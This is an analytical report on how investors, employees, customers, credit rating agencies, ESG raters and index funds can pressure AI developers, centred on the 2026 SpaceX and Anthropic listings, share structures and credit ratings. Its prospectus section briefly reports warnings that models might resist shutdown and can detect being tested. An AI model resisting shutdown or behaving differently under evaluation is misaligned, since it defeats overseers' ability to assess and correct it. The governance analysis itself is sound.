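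The investor complaints that have been made public are about business strategy. In April 2026 an early investor in OpenAI called the company deeply unfocused and asked why it was bothering with corporate customers and coding when it had a billion users, according to TVN24's *OpenAI pod presją inwestorów. Strategiczny zwrot budzi wątpliwości*, which relays reports by the *Financial Times* and Reuters. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, denied that the strategy lacked investors' support. The company added that investors had offered more than the $122 billion it raised in its latest round.

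An investor who cared about safety could model a contract on SoftBank's. It could promise $30 billion if an independent auditor confirmed by a set date that the developer had run every test in its safety framework, and $10 billion if not. Unlike a scorecard grade, this condition would give the developer a specific task, a deadline and a known amount of money to lose by missing it.

Such a contract is unlikely for two reasons. First, an investor that withholds $20 billion may damage the developer and reduce the value of its own stake. It would therefore be tempted to accept a poor audit, as a lender sometimes waives a broken loan condition rather than bankrupt the borrower. Second, a developer with more offers than it needs can take money from an investor who sets no conditions. Safety terms would be more likely if several of the largest investors insisted on them together, or if the developer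 were short of money.

### Staff who want more caution

The staff's success in November 2023 shows how much leverage employees have when hundreds threaten to leave together. Groups of staff who want more caution have usually been smaller. In the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, current and former employees of AI companies asked developers to stop enforcing agreements that bar criticism and to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns about risk, according to TechRepublic. Developers could have met both requests and still released their models.

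In October 2026 three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed wrote to its directors, asking for independent safety audits and warning that developers could lose the ability to observe how their models reason. OpenAI replied that it fully agreed with their recommendations. It had reportedly dismissed them for sharing confidential information with an AI safety company (TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın işten çıkardığı araştırmacılardan yapay zekada güvenlik denetimi çağrısı*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*). OpenAI gives up nothing by agreeing with the letter until it has to let in an auditor or delay a model.

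Owning shares can also discourage staff from pressing for caution. A researcher with $5 million in shares who expects a delay to cut their value by a tenth could lose $500,000 by arguing for it. Resigning is easier for staff who have already sold some shares or can move to a rival. Jan Leike, who helped lead safety work at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic within weeks. His departure may have moved safety expertise from one developer to another without making OpenAI more careful.

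### Customers who rate their suppliers

Large customers can also press a private company, though not always toward safety. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model while Anthropic was still private. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic refused over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. If the Pentagon objected to the safeguards themselves, a safety rating would have had no useful effect on it.

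Companies in other industries routinely have their private suppliers rated. EcoVadis, a French firm, scores suppliers on the environment, labor and human rights, ethics and purchasing. A large customer typically asks a supplier to get a rating, and the supplier pays for it, answers a questionnaire and provides documents. The customer can then demand improvements or buy elsewhere. Because the customer chooses the rater, the supplier can't easily shop for a lenient one, which reduces one danger of issuer-pays ratings. But the score depends heavily on the supplier's documents, and EcoVadis didn't design its general questionnaire to find out whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon.

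Security ratings depend less on the supplier's cooperation. Firms such as BitSight and SecurityScorecard scan the parts of a company's network that anyone can reach from the internet and look for outdated software, exposed services and signs of infection. They can therefore rate a private company even if it doesn't answer any questionnaires. Buyers use the ratings to screen suppliers.

An AI developer could have a good security rating and still fail to protect its models. An outside scan might find an unpatched server, but it can't show how many employees can copy a model's weights or what the model does when a customer gives it access to sensitive systems.

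It isn't clear how many buyers of AI consult safety scorecards, or whether any large buyer requires a minimum grade. The effect of a grade would depend heavily on how buyers used it. Suppose a bank scores bids out of 100, with 60 points for quality, 30 for price and 10 for the supplier's score on the AI Safety Index. On the index's 4.3-point scale, Anthropic would get 6.2 of the 10 points and xAI 1.5. xAI could make up the difference with an 8% advantage in quality.

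A rule against buying from any developer with an F would have a larger effect. It would exclude xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, however good or cheap their models were, much as some funds can't buy bonds below investment grade. Those three would have a strong reason to improve, but the other six would have almost none. The rule might also encourage token gestures, since xAI missed a passing grade by so little that answering the institute's survey could have earned it one.

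Many companies also buy AI through another supplier, so they may check the supplier instead of the developer. A bank that uses OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service has a contract with Microsoft, and its purchasing department may check only Microsoft's security and finances. A safety grade would affect OpenAI only if the bank asked which developer made the model, or if Microsoft asked on its customers' behalf. Microsoft has the contract rights to do that, but it is also one of OpenAI's largest owners and profits when the model sells.

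## What changed when SpaceX and Anthropic sold shares to the public

Two of the nine developers in the July 2026 AI Safety Index went public that year. SpaceX, which owns xAI, began trading on 12 June and raised around $85.7 billion in its initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public (Mealha, 2026, *SpaceX lands investment-grade credit ratings as shares tumble from record high*). Anthropic listed on 19 November. It raised $81.3 billion at first, and further sales and a private placement brought the total to about $120 billion (Mint, *Anthropic made record $81.3bn in IPO, but where the money is going?*).

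Both companies now have public shareholders, a share price and easier access to the bond market. The bond market probably gives outsiders the most leverage of the three, but bond investors have so far shown little interest in AI safety.

### What the prospectuses revealed

A company that sells shares to the American public must publish a prospectus with audited accounts and a list of risks. Anthropic's showed that two customers supplied nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue without long-term contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic would probably listen if either customer raised safety concerns. The accounts also showed a loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, much of it from a one-off charge, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026).

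Investors acted on some of the financial information. A September draft of Anthropic's prospectus mentioned plans to spend $518 billion on data centers and chips. By November, the amended filing listed total commitments of $895 billion to $901 billion. Bond investors had expected Anthropic to get an investment-grade credit rating by the end of the year, but the new disclosures led them to expect a lower one, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Hindustan Times (2026).

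The safety disclosures were long but gave investors less to act on. Risk factors filled 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warned that its models might resist being shut down, and that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). It also admitted that models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, which "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

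That admission appears in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, which also notes that the draft gave no figure for safety spending. Anthropic had said separately that safety work used about 6% of the computing power for its AI research during a sample week in July.

The length of a risk section is a poor guide to how dangerous a company is. Investors can sue over serious risks that a prospectus leaves out, so lawyers have good reason to list every risk they can think of. By page count, Anthropic would look much more dangerous than SpaceX, but the AI Safety Index ranked Anthropic first and gave xAI a failing grade. Auditors check a company's accounts but not whether its safety tests work, so investors now have an audited figure for Anthropic's cash but still have to rely on the company's own claims about its models.

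### A safety delay and the share price

Anthropic's share price has moved too much to show how much investors care about safety, though a public share price could in principle do so. The company sold its shares at $83, and they had fallen to $81.90 by the close on 24 November, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk Despite $1.1 Trillion Valuation*. In early December they were at $121.04 (MarketBeat's *Yorkville Ives Initiates Coverage on Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT)*). Berg and colleagues estimated that an ESG downgrade lowers a company's share return by 2.37% over a year, which is too small an effect to detect in a price that rose by almost half in about two weeks.

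Soon after the listing, Anthropic delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next major model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Coverage Initiated by Analysts at CLSA* listed the delay as bad news for the shares, which rose 4.4% that day. Other news may have outweighed the delay, but this first case doesn't support the fear that public shareholders would immediately punish a developer for being careful.

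A weak share price may not change the priorities of Anthropic's managers after they have raised so much money, according to a *Financial Times* analysis relayed by Mint.

The listing may matter more to the staff, because any who sold shares can now better afford to resign in protest. Insiders other than the founders could sell about 315 million shares from the first day, worth roughly $26 billion at the offer price, though some of those insiders were investment funds.

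### Five kinds of Anthropic share

Anthropic has separated the right to share in its profits from the right to control it. The table is based on Financial Express's account of the prospectus.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company controlled by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | None |
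| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, with some legal exceptions | Generally becomes Class A when sold to an unrelated buyer |
| E | Staff other than the co-founders | On a few matters only | None |

A shareholder might file a proposal asking Anthropic to explain why it weakened its pledge to pause development. If ISS and Glass Lewis both backed the proposal and every Class A share voted for it, it would get 49.9% of the vote and fail. The founders decide by majority how to vote their single F share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so four of them could defeat a proposal that everyone else supported. A Reuters story published by KSL says their power covers shareholder proposals in general and the election of the three directors whom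 the trust doesn't choose.

Even the 49.9% figure overstates outside investors' power, because the founders also hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares between them, counting some options and shares they have yet to receive.

A founder can lose a place in the group by leaving the company, selling too many shares or being removed for misconduct. Once only two founders or their successors remain, the F share's extra votes begin to expire. The board will then divide into three groups, each serving a three-year term, so shareholders still won't be able to use a single meeting to replace all the directors they elect.

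The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, and it elects four of the company's seven directors. It can't dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit explains, but it can replace the directors who could. A safety auditor who convinced the trustees that a model was too dangerous would therefore have more influence over Anthropic than one who convinced fund managers. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. It isn't clear whether they use outside safety ratings.

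### Elon Musk's control of SpaceX

SpaceX has no such trust. Musk's ten-vote shares give him about 82% of the votes, so a proposal he opposes can win at most about 18%. His share of the profits is much smaller, since he held roughly 42% of the equity before the sale, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026).

Only holders of the ten-vote shares can remove Musk as chief executive or chair. In a letter reported by Fortune (2026), a group of pension fund overseers pointed out that, "as a mathematical matter", he can lose his job only by voting against himself.

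SpaceX is incorporated in Texas and has used the state's laws to limit what other shareholders can do. Ervine (2026), in *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes ‘Moonshot’ Literal*, lists several of the restrictions:

- SpaceX has adopted the Texas limits on who may file a shareholder proposal.
- Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf, for example over directors' misconduct, only if they own 3% of it. At a valuation of $2 trillion, that means $60 billion of stock.
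- Directors and officers aren't liable unless they committed fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's powers.
- Most other claims must go to the Texas Business Court or to private arbitration, and shareholders can't bring class actions, in which many people with small losses sue together.

The last restriction makes the prospectus less useful. Suppose a misleading statement about xAI's safeguards cost 100,000 small investors $2,000 each. They could easily find a lawyer for a joint claim of $200 million, but hardly any of them would pay for arbitration on their own. SpaceX would therefore have less to fear from misleading them.

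Musk's pay is unlikely to make up for the missing pressure, because neither of the two awards Ervine describes depends on AI safety. One, of a billion shares, depends on SpaceX's market value and on a permanent colony of a million people on Mars. The other depends on market value and on data centers in space.

Both SpaceX and Anthropic are "controlled companies" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts them from some requirements for independent directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors. It says most of its board is independent, and it has a safety and risk committee with two outside directors, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. Outsiders have more people to persuade at Anthropic than at SpaceX, where Musk decides most questions.

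### Protection from investors, or from everyone

Anthropic's founders can argue that control lets them choose safety over profit. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that its structure could lead to decisions that hurt the share price. It also says it has given up commercially attractive products, such as image and video generators, to concentrate on research and safety. It had earlier limited access to Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic was describing itself to potential buyers of its shares, but the training delay after the listing supports its account.

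Anthropic's founders have also promised 80% of their shares in the company to charity. In Broccardo and colleagues' model, founders resist costly safety measures because they bear so much of the cost. Founders who will give away most of their shares would personally lose much less, though the charities would bear the rest of the loss.

The opposing argument is that founders can use the same votes to ignore good advice. The Straits Times gives the example of Meta, which resisted shareholders' proposals on children's safety for years. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it. Nearly nine in ten votes cast by outside shareholders at Meta's last meeting went against the child-safety proposal, so giving those shareholders control might not have helped. But Meta would have had more reason to listen if its founder could have lost a vote.

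The structure also protects Anthropic from shareholder pressure, which may not be the main danger. In February 2026, nine months before it had any public shareholders, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause. A large part of the reason was competition, which share classes can't protect a developer against.

On balance, Anthropic's arrangement seems better for safety than an ordinary listing, as long as the trustees are well informed and willing to oppose the founders. SpaceX's arrangement offers the same protection from impatient investors but has no equivalent of the trustees. If Musk decides that safety work is a waste of money, the other shareholders can do little except sell their shares.

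### Why bond buyers follow credit ratings

Credit ratings have more direct consequences than any safety scorecard because investors and banks write them into rules and contracts. For example, rules keep many pension funds and insurers from buying bonds rated below investment grade (junk bonds).

The boundary between investment-grade and junk ratings also limits how much a company can borrow. The American market for investment-grade corporate bonds is worth about $8.6 trillion, and the market for junk bonds about $1.7 trillion. If Anthropic wanted to borrow $200 billion, its bonds would equal about 2% of the investment-grade market but 12% of the junk market. With a junk rating, it would probably have to offer much higher interest to find enough buyers.

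In September 2026 a group of banks agreed to lend Anthropic up to $15 billion on terms that change automatically with its credit rating. The interest rate ranges from 0.75 percentage points above a benchmark for an A rating to 1.25 points above it for BBB-, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). The banks will also release the loan's guarantees and their claims on collateral if two of the three largest agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, rate Anthropic investment grade.

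If Anthropic borrowed the full amount, the difference between 0.75 and 1.25 points would be $75 million a year. That is less than half a day's revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when the company took in about $17 billion. The collateral and access to the larger bond market probably matter more to the company than the interest on this loan.

Companies also adapt to the rating agencies before receiving a grade. SpaceX wrote in its prospectus that it aimed to "maintain an investment grade credit rating". It set a minimum cash balance of $25 billion and a limit on its debt relative to earnings, and said it had no plans for dividends or share buybacks, according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Dips On Profit-Taking Despite Investment-Grade Ratings*. SpaceX might have adopted some of these policies anyway, but no safety scorecard has so clearly become a target in a developer's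 plans.

### SpaceX gets investment grade

SpaceX reached its goal of investment-grade ratings six days after it listed. Moody's rated it Baa1, Fitch gave the equivalent BBB+, and S&P gave BBB, one step lower (CNA's *SpaceX gets investment-grade ratings with stable outlook from top agencies*). All three relied heavily on its rocket launches and its satellite internet business, Starlink, and treated AI mostly as an expensive venture with uncertain returns. S&P mentioned the AI business's "many well capitalized competitors" and unclear path to making money, as Cloonan reports in *SpaceX’s strength in space, connectivity supports initial credit ratings, firms say*.

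Critics thought the agencies had been too generous. Moody's gave SpaceX the same rating as Starbucks and Lowe's, and rated it two steps above Musk's Tesla (Herald Business' *Moody's assigns Baa1, S&P gives BBB*). Unlike SpaceX, companies with that rating don't usually burn through cash or depend so much on future growth (The Business Times' *‘A lot of leeway’*, 2026).

SpaceX then sold $25 billion of bonds. The longest-term bonds paid about two percentage points more than American government debt, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). The price of the bonds fell immediately, by enough to shock lenders. The ratings had allowed cautious funds to buy, but investors still judged the debt's value for themselves. They could also form their own view of a developer's safety if they considered its safety rating too lenient.

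### Anthropic waits for the large agencies

Anthropic got its first known credit rating while it was still private. In June 2026, Kroll Bond Rating Agency, a smaller agency, rated it BB+, one step below investment grade. Anthropic gave Kroll its revenue, adjusted operating income and a forecast for the next quarter, but not its free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) or EBITDA (a standard measure of earnings). Kroll estimated those two figures itself and used a risk score instead of a full financial model, according to EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating* (2026).

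Kroll's rating helped finance $35 billion of chips for Anthropic's use. The chipmaker Broadcom guaranteed most of the debt, and that portion paid 5.75% interest. About $4.4 billion had no such guarantee and paid roughly 8.5%, 许 (2026) reports in *Anthropic信用评级曝光*. The 2.75-percentage-point difference cost about $121 million a year. Not all of the difference reflects Anthropic's credit rating, because the unguaranteed lenders would also be repaid last in a default.

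By early September, banks advising Anthropic and OpenAI were pressing for both companies to win investment-grade ratings from the large agencies quickly, according to a *Financial Times* report that Rao (2026) summarizes in *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs*. One of the banks, Morgan Stanley, also led the group that agreed to lend Anthropic $15 billion.

In October the investment firm Blackstone, which was helping to finance Anthropic's chips, told investors that the company might be rated below investment grade after all (EconoTimes' *FT* (2026)). By late November, bond fund managers expected all three large rating agencies to put Anthropic one or two steps below investment grade. None of the agencies appears to have published a rating by early December. Dario Amodei said at the listing that he hoped Anthropic would be rated investment grade in the future.

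A junk rating wouldn't stop Anthropic in the near term, because nearly $70 billion of its commitments fall due within a year and Mint puts its available funds at about $250 billion. But about $447 billion falls due by the end of 2030, so lenders will have much more leverage if revenue grows more slowly than Anthropic expects.

### Agencies paid by the borrowers they rate

The issuer-pays conflict did its worst damage before the 2008 financial crisis, when credit rating agencies gave high grades to investments built from risky American mortgages. The banks selling these investments wanted high grades and could go to another agency if they didn't get them.

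GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI* sees a similar danger in AI, and expects the agencies to face heavy pressure to judge Anthropic and OpenAI by new measures that make them look better than cash flow and debt do. It also notes that many of the mortgage risks in 2008 were hidden in complicated products, while thousands of commentators have already described the risks of the AI boom. The agencies would therefore find it harder to claim afterwards that nobody had warned them.

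The small number of large AI developers makes the conflict worse. If an agency charged 0.05% of the value of each bond, a developer that borrowed $200 billion over several years would pay it $100 million. Losing that developer over a strict grade would cost the agency much more than losing an ordinary client.

Rating agencies may have business ties to a developer beyond the rating fee. Moody's sells its data and credit research through Anthropic's Claude, according to its page *Anthropic partnership*. That doesn't show that its analysts would favor Anthropic, and the partnership may be a small part of Moody's business, but investors should know about it when Moody's publishes a grade.

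So far the evidence of bias is mixed. Many bond investors thought SpaceX's ratings were generous, and Kroll rated Anthropic without figures that most lenders would want. But Kroll still put Anthropic below investment grade, and the bankers' lobbying hasn't visibly won a better rating from any other agency.

Having investors pay would not remove the problem. A fund that is allowed to buy only investment-grade bonds might welcome a generous grade, because it could then earn more interest without breaking its rules.

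### Whether safety affects a credit rating

The credit ratings of SpaceX and Anthropic bear no resemblance to their safety grades.

| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Credit rating | MSCI's ESG rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | F for xAI | Baa1, BBB+ and BBB, all investment grade | CCC, the lowest |
| Anthropic | C+, the highest | BB+ from Kroll; similar grades expected from the large agencies | None widely reported |

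The agencies were consistent, because SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses can help repay its debts even if xAI fails. Moody's mentioned "operational, regulatory, and ESG risks" in SpaceX's AI plans, but it linked these to data centers and their on-site power generation. It didn't mention the risk that a model might escape control or help someone build a weapon.

Moody's did consider governance when it rated SpaceX, warning that Musk's concentrated voting power limits the board's independence and leaves the company dependent on one person. It still gave SpaceX a higher rating than S&P did, so these concerns can't have lowered its rating much.

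Anthropic's prospectus describes how a safety failure could hurt lenders by leading to lawsuits, lost customers and new laws. The company adds that a serious accident at any leading developer could damage the whole industry, even if Anthropic's own models were not involved. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that, for investors, the more immediate question about misbehaving models is whether AI companies can keep growing.

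Credit analysts would struggle to reflect such risks in a credit rating. If a company has a 2% chance of defaulting over five years for ordinary reasons, a 0.1% yearly chance of a bankrupting accident would raise that to about 2.5%. Halving the accident risk would lower the total to about 2.2%. No agency can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe precisely enough to detect that difference.

Lenders should nevertheless have more reason than shareholders to want caution. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has borrowed $50 billion and is thinking of releasing a model early. The release has a 95% chance of earning $40 billion in extra profit and a 5% chance of causing an accident that bankrupts the developer. Shareholders' expected gain is $38 billion and their expected loss is $25 billion, so they might accept. Lenders get none of the extra profit and could lose $2.5 billion on average,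 so they would be better off if the developer waited.

Lenders could therefore ask for safety conditions, such as an outside audit before each major release. The reported terms of Anthropic's bank loan cover interest, guarantees and collateral, but apparently not safety.

Heavy borrowing and long contracts can also discourage a developer from pausing its work. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business up to $120.5 billion for computing power, at about $3.1 billion a month once all of it is available (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026)). If Anthropic stopped using that capacity for three months, it would still owe about $9.3 billion. Pausing only training would cost less, because the same chips could serve customers. But Anthropic earns most of its revenue from usage while many of its costs are fixed, and it warns that slow growth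 could lead to default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A rating agency concerned about default may therefore view a long pause unfavorably.

The contract also links SpaceX's credit to Anthropic's. Moody's cited $75 billion of computing deals with Anthropic and Google as a sign that SpaceX's AI business could succeed. An accident that stopped Anthropic from paying would also hurt SpaceX's lenders, so they have a financial reason to care about Anthropic's safety even though they never lent it money.

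### ESG ratings and index funds

MSCI rated SpaceX on 11 June 2026, the day before the company listed. It gave SpaceX an overall rating of CCC, with 3.2 out of 10 for governance and 1 out of 10 for controversies. On 22 June, after the press had reported the rating, SpaceX's shares fell almost 6% before the market opened. Musk dismissed the rating with a joke about rocket propulsion (Tolomia (2026), in *SpaceX stock sinks after receiving the lowest possible ESG rating*).

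The link between MSCI's rating and the fall is doubtful, though headlines blamed MSCI. SpaceX's shares had already dropped 18% from their peak over two days the week before, when the rating wasn't the news. The company was also about to sell bonds.

ESG Post's *SpaceX shares slide after MSCI assigns lowest ESG rating* reports that index providers were meanwhile adding SpaceX to major indexes faster than usual, which required the funds that track those indexes to buy its shares regardless of MSCI's rating. Anthropic is due to join the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, on 21 December. JPMorgan estimates that index funds will have to buy about $12.7 billion of Anthropic's shares, or around 1% of the company.

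Index funds would buy far more of Anthropic than ESG funds would be likely to sell after a bad rating. ESG funds sell only about 0.004% of a typical company over the two years after a downgrade, according to Berg and colleagues' figures. The index funds' purchases would be more than a hundred times as large, and a poor safety grade could not prevent them.
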